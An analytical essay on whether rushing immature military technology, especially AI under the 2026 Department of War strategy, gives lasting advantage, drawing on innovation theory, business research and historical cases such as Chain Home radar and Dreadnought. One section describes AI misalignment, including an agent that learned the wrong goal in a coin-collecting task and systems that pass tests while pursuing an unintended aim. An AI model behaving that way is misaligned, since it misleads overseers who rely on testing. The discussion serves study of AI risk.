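# Whether fielding immature military technology first confers lasting advantage

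## What is the argument for fielding military technology before it is ready?

Armed forces normally test a new weapon before they issue it to troops, which can take years. Governments in rivalry often hear that they should cut testing short, put the weapon into service now and fix its faults in use, so that they stay ahead of the side that waits. As the Second World War ended, the US secretaries of war and of the navy wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that "the competitive time element in developing those weapons and tactics may be decisive". They were asking for research to continue in peacetime, not for weapons to be fielded early. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), quoted their letter in support of early fielding. His speech, available from the Department of War as *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete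 Hegseth at SpaceX*, was mainly about artificial intelligence (AI).

### What it means to be first

A state can be first to invent a technology, first to demonstrate it in a trial, or first to field it, which means giving it to operational units for real use. Effective use at scale comes later and requires enough of the systems, people who know how to operate them, and tactics that exploit them.

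One state can invent a military technology and others can find a better use for it. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz, later a Pentagon official, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. The British were the world's best at fighting with battleships, and they pictured the carrier as a floating base for spotter planes that would help the battleships. The Japanese and US navies used it as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare.

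A technology is immature until someone has shown that it works reliably under the conditions in which troops will use it. A system can therefore do well on a test range and still be immature for a war in which an enemy tries to jam or fool it. Engineers commonly grade maturity by technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from a basic scientific principle to a system with a record of successful operation. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that such assessments miss factors specific to AI, and proposes a separate framework for judging whether an AI component is reliable, safe and suitable for combat.

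Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's older AI systems did one task and stayed fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change every few months. A frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) may therefore be out of date before anyone has established that it is mature. This is an argument for early fielding, since a military that insisted on full maturity might never field a current model.

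The first mover is the state that fields a technology before its rivals. A fast follower lets another state go first and fields its own version soon after, often a more mature one. The lead is the time between one side's effective use of the capability and the other's, so a state can field first and still fall behind. Suppose one state fields an unreliable drone in 2030 and needs four years to make it work in battle, while its rival waits, fields a sound drone in 2032 and uses it well by 2033. The first mover reaches effective use in 2034, a year after its rival, despite fielding two years earlier.

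A lasting advantage is a gain in fighting power that remains even after a rival copies the capability and adopts countermeasures, which are devices, tactics or changes in behaviour that reduce the capability's effect.

### The argument in premises

Advocates of early fielding seldom lay out their case step by step. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Rivalry is a race. Both sides are after the same capability, and what counts is who is ahead.
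2. Testing costs time, and the rival can use that time.
3. The first state to field the technology gains a lead.
4. The lead lasts, because the rival cannot soon copy the technology or blunt it.
5. Therefore the risk of delay exceeds the risk of failure, and the state should field before the technology is ready.

The strength of the argument depends largely on how big and how lasting an advantage the fourth premise promises. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a Harvard debate in which the students defending the strategy argued that a decisive advantage could matter so much between great powers that the United States cannot wait for proper legislation. They preferred an imperfect strategy today to a perfect one tomorrow. That reasoning justifies risking almost any failure if the lead is decisive and permanent, but far less if it lasts eighteen months. The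 opposing team answered that winning a race is not in itself a strategy, and that speed does not make a country secure without governance and supply chains to support it.

The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated premise that failures do little lasting harm. Early faults must become apparent quickly, engineers must be able to fix them, and the failures must not leave behind a poor design or operators who refuse to use the next version. Otherwise, a state could gain its lead and still lose more from the failures than it gained.

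We can grant the first premise for the sake of argument, at least between the United States and China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes Chinese state-directed projects, competitions and procurement pipelines that serve much the same purpose as the American push. The second premise is true in the short run, though critics dispute what follows from it. The third and fourth, and the unstated premise about failure, need testing, and they are claims about history as much as about AI. Armies have fielded tanks, jets, rockets and guided weapons in various states of readiness, and their rivals have had decades to respond.

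A related argument, easily confused with this one, is that troops need equipment now, even if it is imperfect. In November 2025, Hegseth told defence executives that the department would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", as quoted in Inside Defense's *Hegseth warns defense companies to get on board with major acquisition transformation*. Acquisition risk is the chance that a purchase disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops go into action without something they need. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations) notes that in the same speech Hegseth called an "85 percent solution" that troops have today far better than an unachievable perfect one. He may well be right, whether or not any lead lasts. A soldier under attack benefits from a jammer that works most of the time even if the enemy fields a better one next year. This argument supports filling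 urgent gaps with imperfect equipment, but it gives no reason to think that the side that fields first will stay ahead.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The current statement of the race argument is *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (US Department of War, 2026), a memorandum from Hegseth to the department's senior leaders. He directed the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and "therefore speed wins". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, put it more strongly in the department's press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*: "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

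The memorandum's central judgement is almost word for word the conclusion of the argument above. Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He did not estimate either risk, but he did state the premise that the argument leaves out, saying he wanted "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement".

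He was less explicit about the fourth premise. He assumed that the United States already has a lead, based partly on two decades of combat data, and called for pushing out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". This is different from claiming that a single early fielding confers a lasting advantage. Under his approach, the lead lasts only if the leader keeps renewing it, so the United States would have to be faster in every round and use each update effectively.

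To put this judgement into practice, Hegseth set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration to users within six months. The projects differ greatly in how much harm a failure could do. GenAI.mil gives commercial AI models to the department's three million civilian and military staff, while Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. The same preference for speed covers both, although an agent that misidentifies a target may kill the wrong people and a chatbot that misstates a travel rule only wastes someone's afternoon.

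Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the department's AI work, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. That is fast by the department's standards. Software needs an authorisation to operate, which certifies that it is secure enough to run on a government network, and Kane and Chaudhry say a single authorisation can take twelve to eighteen months. The department has not always met the target. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT joined the tools approved for unclassified work in August 2026, after months of security testing.

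The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael's office. The board may waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules made by the department or the executive branch, but not acts of Congress. It can refer obstacles it lacks the power to remove to higher officials for a quick decision. Hegseth did not list specific rules, but he named the areas in which he wanted "blockers" gone: data sharing, authorisations to operate, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. His list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which puts testing itself among the obstacles, although the loose wording could also be read as a promise to remove whatever delays testing. FPRI's reading is close to the first: it takes the plan as a signal that compliance requirements can no longer block the timetable for fielding.

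Another provision required contracts for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, so that companies could not use their own policies to restrict the military's lawful use of a model.

### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

Hegseth never defined "alignment", and the meaning of his central sentence depends on it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), interprets the word in its technical sense from AI research, as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives their makers intend. In one of the paper's examples, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in an obstacle course. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went past it to the right-hand edge.

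CNAS distinguishes misalignment from unreliability, and the difference bears directly on whether failures do little harm. An unreliable system tends to get better as its makers improve it, but a misaligned one may only get better at pursuing the wrong aim. It can pass its tests for as long as the wrong aim and the right one produce the same behaviour. Fielding first and fixing later depends on users noticing what needs fixing. They may not notice misalignment until conditions change, and in war the enemy is trying to change those conditions.

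Hegseth may have used "alignment" in its ordinary, organisational sense of agreement among offices and policies, meaning that a system should go out before every committee has signed off. There is decent evidence for this reading. In the Department of War transcript, his remark about imperfect alignment comes straight after a complaint that the department works on "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" only for the fit between one policy and another. The technical sense fits his subject better, however, and neither text settles which he meant. In practice the two senses are close, because some of those committees would check whether the system does what its makers intended.

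### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump extended the policy of acceleration to all the national security agencies, including the intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and stated the goal as "a decisive and enduring AI advantage", which restates the fourth premise as an aim. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models widely available "without delay". The public text gives no number of days; the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's memorandum.

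The assurance pillar goes further than anything in the January document. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and Trump defined each word. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one maintains its performance outside the conditions its designers planned for. People can monitor and correct a controllable system, and they can shape the internal behaviour of a steerable one so that it pursues given objectives. Steerability comes close to alignment in the technical sense. If Hegseth meant alignment in that sense, he had told the department to tolerate flaws in a property that Trump soon required.

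Assurance also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI and gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that a rapid update could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force.

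Analysts disagree about how much the assurance clauses will restrain the push for speed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, reads the directive as requiring both speed and safeguards, without trading one for the other. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests, but doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out the safeguards. Kane and Chaudhry object on more practical grounds that Trump assigned no office or money to the work of assurance.

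### The critics' reply

Most critics of the January strategy do not defend the old pace, and Kane and Chaudhry call the removal of barriers long overdue. Their main reply is that competition depends on how broadly a military integrates a capability, and that fielding the most advanced system first helps little if the force cannot absorb it. Waiving a testing requirement does not fix a shortage of people able to run the tests. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise locates the core problem in the lack of proper evaluation. This changes the second premise, because testing delays fielding but may bring effective use forward. Operators who do not know how a system fails learn to distrust it and work around it. Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*,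 add that the department now measures success by the rate of adoption and leaves out reliability. That is somewhat unfair, since Hegseth asked for measures of "mission impact" as well as of use, though only a force that can evaluate its systems could measure that impact honestly. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up the security review, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, and keep a separate, independent test of whether the system does what its vendor claims.

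## When should being first pay, according to theories of military innovation?

How long a lead lasts depends partly on how fast military innovations spread. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz expected states to imitate a successful rival quickly. If he was right, fielding first would seldom give a state a long lead. But Emily Goldman and Richard Andres later argued in *Systemic Effects of Military Innovation and Diffusion* (1999) that new ways of fighting spread unevenly. Goldman's work on the Ottoman Empire, which Horowitz cites, suggests that a society's cultural openness helps predict whether it will experiment with them.

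### Adoption-capacity theory

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), explains the unevenness by what an innovation requires of the states that adopt it. He defines a major military innovation as a major change in the conduct of war, intended to let leading militaries turn their resources into power more efficiently. A new machine is only part of such a change. Several navies, for example, have acquired an aircraft carrier without mastering carrier warfare.

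A military innovation begins to spread when a first mover's actions make the innovation's full potential reasonably clear to everyone else. Horowitz calls this the demonstration point, and for nuclear weapons it was the bombing of Hiroshima. Other states can then try to adopt or counter the innovation, form alliances, or stay neutral. Their choice depends largely on how much money and reorganisation adoption would require.

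Horowitz calls the money needed to adopt an innovation its financial intensity. This depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware, and is lower for technologies that also have civilian uses. Organisational capital is a force's ability to change its doctrine, education and training. Nobody can observe this directly, so Horowitz estimated it from how broadly a force defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without a change of regime or defeat in a major war. The last measure matters because a force that has recently lost a war has fewer established practices to abandon.

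Higher demands of either kind slow an innovation's spread. Expensive innovations favour states that are already rich. Innovations that upend an organisation tend to give the first mover a longer lead, and they can favour smaller and newer forces, because powerful militaries are often set in their ways. Together these rules give four combinations:

| Cost | Reorganisation | Spread and lead | Who tends to gain | Horowitz's case |
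|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Slowest spread, longest lead | The few rich states that can also reorganise | Carrier warfare |
| High | Low | Slow spread, limited by money | Established powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Patchy spread, long lead over rigid rivals | Young, flexible forces | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Fastest spread, shortest lead | Weaker states and groups | None |

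Battleships, the other innovation he studied, came out as medium on both scales.

Whatever keeps rivals from copying an innovation usually burdens the first mover too, which complicates the argument for early fielding. The longest leads come from changes that force a military to retrain, promote different people and give up favoured roles. The Pentagon can issue a new system next month, but those changes take longer. Fielding early lengthens the lead only if it gets the reorganisation started sooner.

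Fielding an immature system may also let rivals respond sooner. In a talk summarised by NSI, a research company, Horowitz divided military innovation into invention, incubation, implementation and diffusion. An innovation makes its "debut" when a force moves from incubation, the period of experiment and testing, to implementation. A state that fields an immature system brings the debut forward, and its rivals can start learning from the system while its own troops are still working out how to use it.

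Rivals that can't copy an innovation may still be able to counter it. A *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* quotes his observation that most countries would much rather counter the carrier, with submarines and anti-ship missiles, than adopt carrier warfare. A leader can also undermine its own position. The battleship *Dreadnought*, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every older battleship, including Britain's own. Horowitz argues that this helped Germany gain ground after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large, outdated fleet to convert or abandon.

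The organisational half of the theory has drawn heavy criticism. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* objects that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital. An analyst could therefore reason in a circle, inferring from a state's success in adopting an innovation that it had the capacity to do so.

The statistical evidence is also open to dispute. Horowitz analysed 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in their *Authors' Response*, pointed out that he counted each group's age from its founding to 2006, even if it had lasted only a year. Of the 41 groups that adopted the tactic, 18 formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of these may have formed with suicide attacks in mind. When Gilli and Gilli accounted for the strength of each group's incentive to use the tactic,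 the age effect lost statistical significance in seven of their nine models. They accept that organisational obstacles matter in general, and found in other work that such obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. The theory is a fair guide to which leads should last longer, but it is not a sound basis for predicting how many years they will last.

### Where military AI comes from

In his 2018 article, Horowitz applied the theory to narrow AI systems, each built for one task. He argued that how long a lead lasts depends on where the militarily useful technology comes from.

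If military AI comes from commercial research, it should spread fast. Companies in many countries can profit by copying one another, and some publish their methods or release their software. Training a model takes expensive hardware, but running a finished one takes much less, so countries that could not train a model may still be able to use one. Leads would then be short, and Horowitz expected militaries to compete on numbers and on skill in use. In 1940, for example, the British and French had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as the Germans did, but lost because the Germans combined them better.

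Military-only research should give longer leads, because a rival has to steal the technology or work it out from what it can observe. Horowitz's main example is battle-management software that coordinates an operation at machine speed, which has no obvious civilian counterpart. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, needs extra protection against hacking and deception before troops can rely on it. But he warns against using stealth aircraft as the model for military AI, because stealth has been uniquely hard to copy.

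Hegseth's GenAI.mil project relies on commercial models, so any advantage from it has to come mostly from using them better than the rival uses similar ones. His Agent Network project is closer to the military-only case. Even if its agents run on commercial models, the connections to sensors, weapons and command procedures would be the military's own, and a rival could not simply download them.

Reorganisation could still be the harder part. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that AI plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, but expects wider adoption to be more difficult, especially in physical autonomous systems such as drones. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz similarly feared that American companies would lead the world in breakthroughs while their government lagged in adopting them, and that China might make them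 later but adopt them faster.

Horowitz also questioned whether the AI race has an endpoint. The winner would take everything only if the most advanced AI brought a sudden jump in capability and that jump made everything the runner-up has worthless. He sees reasons to doubt both conditions.

### First movers in business

Business schools once taught that the first firm into a market wins. In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three ways this could be true. The pioneer may gain technological leadership, it may secure scarce assets before its rivals, and its customers may find it expensive or difficult to switch to a later brand. They later added network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it. In their 2012 chapter, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, they advise suspicion of anyone who claims a first-mover advantage without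 naming a plausible mechanism, which is good advice for defence ministries too.

Technological leadership has the clearest military counterpart. Firms protect their lead with patents, secrecy and accumulated experience, while militaries can rely only on the last two. These protections are often weak even for firms. Lieberman and Montgomery cite the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's costs and duplicated 60 per cent of them within four years.

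A military can also secure scarce assets, such as specialist engineers, advanced chips or overseas bases, before its rival does. In his encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage*, Lieberman says he thinks such pre-emption seldom brings a large advantage, at least for firms.

Switching costs can protect a pioneer's market in business, but in war they can make it harder for the pioneer to replace its own early design. A company that has trained its staff on one supplier's software may keep buying it after a better product appears. In war, the switching costs fall on the first mover's own force, which has bought spare parts and trained its people on the early design, while the enemy can build whatever it likes. Allies are a partial exception, because a country that has bought American aircraft and data links finds it expensive to switch, and the shared network grows more useful as others join.

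Nearly all the advantages of following in business also apply to the military. A follower can learn from the pioneer's research and wait until it is clear which design works best, avoiding spending on dead ends. It also has less old equipment to defend. A pioneer may fail because something it depends on isn't ready. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study by Ron Adner and Rahul Kapoor of firms that make the tools for printing circuits on chips. Firms that moved first into a new generation of tools did badly when other suppliers were still struggling with the masks and light-sensitive coatings that the tools required. An army that fields an autonomous drone before it has the radio links, repair crews and tactics to go with it could easily fail for the same reason.

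Evidence from business only modestly favours pioneers. They tend to hold larger market shares, but their results for profit and survival are much less favourable. Among money market funds, first movers averaged a 29.2 per cent share and second movers 19.2 per cent. William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were more profitable for their first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis traced 36 product categories and found that 47 per cent of pioneers failed, although Lieberman and Montgomery dispute how they classified some firms. The average time before a rival entered also fell, from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

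UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (2026) quotes Lieberman as saying that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", though he allows that being first is sometimes better. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers have a better chance when both the market and the technology change slowly. Those conditions hardly describe AI.

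Strong firms may also be more likely to go first, so their success may come from their strength rather than their timing. The same problem arises in military history. If a rich, well-organised navy fields a new ship first and goes on to dominate, it might have dominated even if it had fielded the ship later.

### Krepinevich on mastery, Ding on diffusion

The strongest reason for going first in war is that an army with a year's lead may defeat its enemy and end the contest within that year. The business comparison leaves this out, because a company can rarely eliminate its competitors so quickly. Andrew Krepinevich, a strategy analyst and former soldier, argues in *The Origins of Victory* (2023) that disruptive military innovation determines the fates of great powers, and that the first to master a new way of war gains a great advantage. One of his cases is Germany's combination of tanks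 and aircraft. The Allies had adopted the same methods, with far more of both, by the end of the Second World War, but this was long after France had fallen.

In *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, a review of Krepinevich's book, the historian Richard Overy (2024) gives more weight to how soon rivals catch up. He notes that the German lead was very short, and that Britain's new battleships, which Krepinevich also discusses, fought an indecisive battle at Jutland in 1916. But he reports, without disputing it, Krepinevich's view that successful innovators needed above all original thinkers and a clear concept of how to fight.

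A state can field a system without having mastered its use. Krepinevich's thesis supports finding and adopting a new way of fighting quickly, but it gives little support to issuing equipment that nobody yet knows how to use. An advocate of early fielding could fairly reply that troops often discover the new way of fighting by using the equipment. If so, the case for early fielding rests more on how much they learn than on being first.

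In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, shift the balance of power over decades, and that the state that spreads them most widely through its economy pulls ahead even if others lead in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany excelled in advanced industries such as chemicals, but in Ding's account the United States rose further because it had the engineers and training to spread new machinery across many industries. Ding writes mainly about economic power, but Overy concludes from the book that military success required supplying new technology in large numbers as well as inventing it.

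Krepinevich and Ding can both be right, because they are considering different time spans. A brief lead can decide a short war if the war happens while the lead lasts. In a decades-long rivalry or a years-long war, the side that equips and trains its whole force has time to overtake the side that went first. Advocates of speed therefore need to say whether they expect a short war during the lead or a longer contest.

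### Counting months of advantage

These arguments can be compared by the number of months in which one side has a capability that the other lacks, with each month weighted by how well the capability works. A month at full effectiveness counts as 1, and a month at 60 per cent counts as 0.6.

In an invented example, the mature version of a system will be ready at month 6 and a rival will match it at month 12. A state that waits gets 6 months of full advantage. If it instead fields the system now at 60 per cent effectiveness, the first six months add the equivalent of 3.6 months of full advantage, for a total of 9.6. On these assumptions, early fielding is better.

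The assumptions ignore how early fielding can change both sides' timetables. Repairs to the early version may occupy the engineers who should be finishing the mature one, delaying it to month 8. The rival, having seen the system in use, may match it by month 9. The state then gets eight months at 60 per cent, equivalent to 4.8 months of full advantage, plus one month of full advantage. The total is 5.8, slightly worse than waiting.

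| What happens | Partial months | Full months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state waits | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| It fields now, with no side effects | 3.6 | 6 | 9.6 |
| It fields now, and repairs delay the mature version | 4.8 | 4 | 8.8 |
| It fields now, and the rival speeds up | 3.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| It fields now, and both happen | 4.8 | 1 | 5.8 |

A short formula shows what drives the result. Let *e* be the effectiveness of the early version, *T* the months until the mature version would be ready if the state waited, *d* the delay from repairs, and *x* the number of months by which exposure brings the rival forward. The gain from fielding now instead of waiting is

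*eT* − (1 − *e*)*d* − *x*

In the worst case above, that is 3.6 − 0.8 − 3, or a loss of 0.2.

Most of the loss comes from the rival's reaction. Each month of repair delay takes away only 0.4 of a month's advantage, because the early version stays in service at 60 per cent, while each month by which the rival speeds up takes away a full month. Neither setback alone would reverse the answer. Both together do, but so narrowly that early fielding would again be favoured if the early version worked at 65 per cent, or if the rival gained two and a half months instead of three.

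The formula does not include the month when the rival would have caught up anyway (month 12 in the example), so a technology's rapid spread is not in itself a reason to wait. Rapid spread reduces the advantage whether a military waits or rushes, and a smaller advantage justifies less risk to lives or to troops' trust in the system.

The case for early fielding is strongest when a technology takes a long time to mature. If the mature version would not be ready until month 12, waiting would yield nothing, while fielding now would yield 7.2 before any side effects. Fast-changing frontier models are roughly in this position. Learning by fielding also helps, though less than its advocates might hope. If troops' experience brought the mature version forward from month 6 to month 4, the total would rise from 9.6 to 10.4.

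The worst case is a system that barely works but reveals a good idea to rivals. At 20 per cent effectiveness, six months of early use equal only 1.2 months of fully effective use, and a rival that speeds up its own work by six weeks cancels that advantage. Effectiveness can even be negative if a force gives up methods that worked to adopt one that doesn't, a danger that Kendrick Kuo has studied as harmful innovation.

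These calculations count every month equally, although a month of advantage matters far more in war than in peacetime. If war is likely within six months, the 60 per cent version may be the only one that troops get to use in it. If war comes at month 9, a state that fielded early will, in the worst case, have had its whole lead in peacetime and face a rival that has just caught up, while a state that waited would still have three months of its lead left.

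## Which states kept an advantage after fielding first?

Britain's air defences in the summer of 1940 are the best historical evidence for fielding immature technology first. Britain had a working chain of radar stations when the German air force attacked, because its engineers had settled for crude equipment instead of waiting for something better. The battleship *Dreadnought*, the atomic bomb and the aircraft carrier are equally famous firsts, but the states that fielded them gained very different amounts from their leads.

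The table shows how long each lead lasted and includes stealth aircraft for comparison. The figures for radar and stealth are estimates from *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis written at the US Air Force's graduate school for strategists.

| Innovation | First in service | Rival's answer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Just under three years |
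| Aircraft carrier | Britain, September 1918 | United States and Japan, 1922 | Three and a half years as sole owner |
| Radar-directed air defence | Britain, by July 1940 | Germany, once Allied bombing began in earnest | About nine months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, August 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | Four years |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, mid-1980s | Chinese and Russian defences, about 2002 | Nearly twenty years |

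### Britain's "third best" radar

In January 1935 the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio scientist, whether radio waves could power a death ray. He said they could not, but might detect aircraft. On 26 February his team picked up a BBC transmitter's signal bouncing off a bomber near Daventry. In his memoirs, quoted in Glueckstein (2022), he summed up his approach as "Give them the third best to go on with", adding that the second best would come too late and the best would never come.

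Chain Home, the line of coastal stations that followed, fitted the slogan. It worked on a wavelength of about 12 metres, while German sets used much shorter waves and gave more accurate positions. RealClearHistory's *WW II* (2021) calls it "dead end technology" with serious shortcomings. Low-flying aircraft could fly under its coverage, so Britain added a second type of station, Chain Home Low. Battle of Britain 1940's *Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations* counts 22 Chain Home stations and 30 Chain Home Low stations in July 1940. All the radar Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.

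The crude radar worked because of the organisation around it. Each station telephoned its sightings to a filter room, where staff reconciled reports from several stations. They passed the result to operations rooms, where controllers directed fighters by radio. Once raiders crossed the coast, observers with field glasses tracked them. Fighters could therefore wait on the ground until a raid approached, instead of wearing out pilots and engines on standing patrols. German units had better sets, but nobody combined their reports centrally.

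The Germans also misread the evidence of British radar. Their signals chief, General Wolfgang Martini, learned of the 12-metre transmissions but could not believe anyone would use such a long wavelength for radar. In July 1940 the head of Luftwaffe intelligence left the radar network out of his survey of British air power.

Britain tested this system for years before relying on it, even though Watson-Watt could fairly be called an advocate of early fielding. Campbell's *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* describes trials that began at Biggin Hill airfield in August 1936, before the airfield had any radar. Officers on the ground received a bomber's approximate position and worked out a course for the fighters. When the bombers flew a straight course agreed in advance, the fighters intercepted them on 26 of 28 runs. The RAF then let the bombers change course, height and speed, and some interceptions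 failed. By April 1937, the controllers were getting fighters to within three miles of a bomber flying this way in 85 per cent of twenty experiments.

Only one of the five radar stations due to take part in an air exercise in September 1936 was ready, and nobody had tested it properly. Robert Hanbury Brown, one of the operators, recalled in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* that he and two colleagues sat silently at their screens, with nothing to report, while important visitors looked over their shoulders. He called the demonstration "nearly disastrous". The failure embarrassed Watson-Watt, but it happened in peacetime, and Britain had almost four years to put it right. From 1937 a group at Bawdsey, the research station on the Suffolk coast, worked with the RAF to develop the filter room. The filter room moved to Fighter Command's headquarters and took control there in November 1938.

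When Watson-Watt met Winston Churchill in June 1936, he complained that the Air Ministry was moving too slowly and had never tried out its direction-finding organisation in anything like wartime conditions.

Chain Home was third best in performance but not in reliability. It was immature in September 1936 and had become a mature system of modest quality by July 1940. Watson-Watt's "third best" slogan supports choosing a simple design early and using the time saved for trials and drill, but not skipping the trials. Britain gained by letting the RAF practise with stations before the chain was complete, and to that extent the case favours early fielding.

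It is harder to say how long the lead lasted. Adolf Galland, who later commanded Germany's fighters, thought Germany never made up the disadvantage during the war. Brow's figure of nine months is much shorter, though still longer than the battle, which lasted less than four. The lead did not extend to night fighting, because the RAF's airborne radar didn't work well until 1941, months after German bombers had switched to attacking at night. But Britain had its lead when it most needed one, since Germany had to win control of the air before it could invade.

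### *Dreadnought* and the case for holding back

Britain built *Dreadnought* unusually quickly, laying it down in October 1905 and completing it in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns instead of the usual four, and steam turbines made it faster than other battleships. The design was bold, but the navy had already used turbines in smaller ships, and it sent *Dreadnought* on a long experimental cruise to Trinidad before the ship began routine service with the fleet.

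The dreadnought outclassed Britain's own older fleet too, which partly reset the naval race. Germany commissioned its first dreadnought, *Nassau*, less than three years after Britain's. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli contrast this quick imitation with China's struggle to match American fighter jets, and argue that growing complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to copy.

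Britain's old fleet would soon have become obsolete even if Britain had waited, because the United States and Japan were already working on battleships with many more heavy guns. Going first gave Britain a head start. It still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, but it owed that margin to its shipyards and to Parliament's willingness to pay, which let it keep building after Germany caught up.

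Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy who pushed *Dreadnought* through, believed that a leading navy should let its rivals spend their money on the current type of ship, then leap to a new type that makes those ships obsolete. He called this "plunging". *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology* (Blanken and Lepore, 2011) turns the idea into a formal model. Each state can introduce a new technology, mimic its rival's level or withdraw from the contest, and it may field any level of technology that it can build. In this model, a state with a large lead should sometimes hold back its best design and release it only to trump a rival's efforts.

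In a hypothetical case, the leading navy has second-generation ships at sea and a third-generation design ready to build. Its rival will match the second generation in four years, and would need five years to copy the third once it appeared. If the leader fields the new ships now, the rival skips the second generation and catches up in year five. If the leader waits until year four, when the rival matches its current ships, the leader stays ahead until year nine. The rival will also have spent four years' money on ships that are already out of date.

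Waiting leaves the leader with a smaller margin in the early years. It makes sense only if that margin is still enough to win, the leader can keep the design secret and field it quickly when needed, and the rival does not invent it independently. A leader that holds a design back can spend the time testing it, so the model gives a second reason to delay an immature system when no rival is close.

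*America Needs a New 'Dreadnought Strategy'*, a later article by Blanken and Stephen Rodriguez (2017), offers British submarine policy as a real example. Submarines threatened Britain's surface fleet, so the navy did not want to encourage them. In 1901 Sir Arthur Wilson, the officer responsible for ship design, wrote that the navy had tested a promising submarine in about 1879, found it practicable and dropped it. He claimed that treating inventors this way had delayed the submarine by about twenty years. Britain changed its policy once Germany began its naval build-up, and by 1914 it had more submarines than Germany.

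Wilson's figure of twenty years is hard to believe, because French and American inventors built working submarines in the 1880s and 1890s without British encouragement, and everyone had to wait for better engines and batteries. Still, the change of policy fits the article's advice to hold back when competition is weak and press ahead when it is intense. Advocates of speed would say they face intense competition.

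### What the nuclear monopoly bought

The United States was clearly the first to field an atomic bomb, and of these cases, the bomb came closest to being used before testing. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a prior nuclear test because the designers trusted the bomb's simple gun mechanism and had no uranium to spare. They trusted the more complicated plutonium design less, so they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945 before the United States dropped one on Nagasaki.

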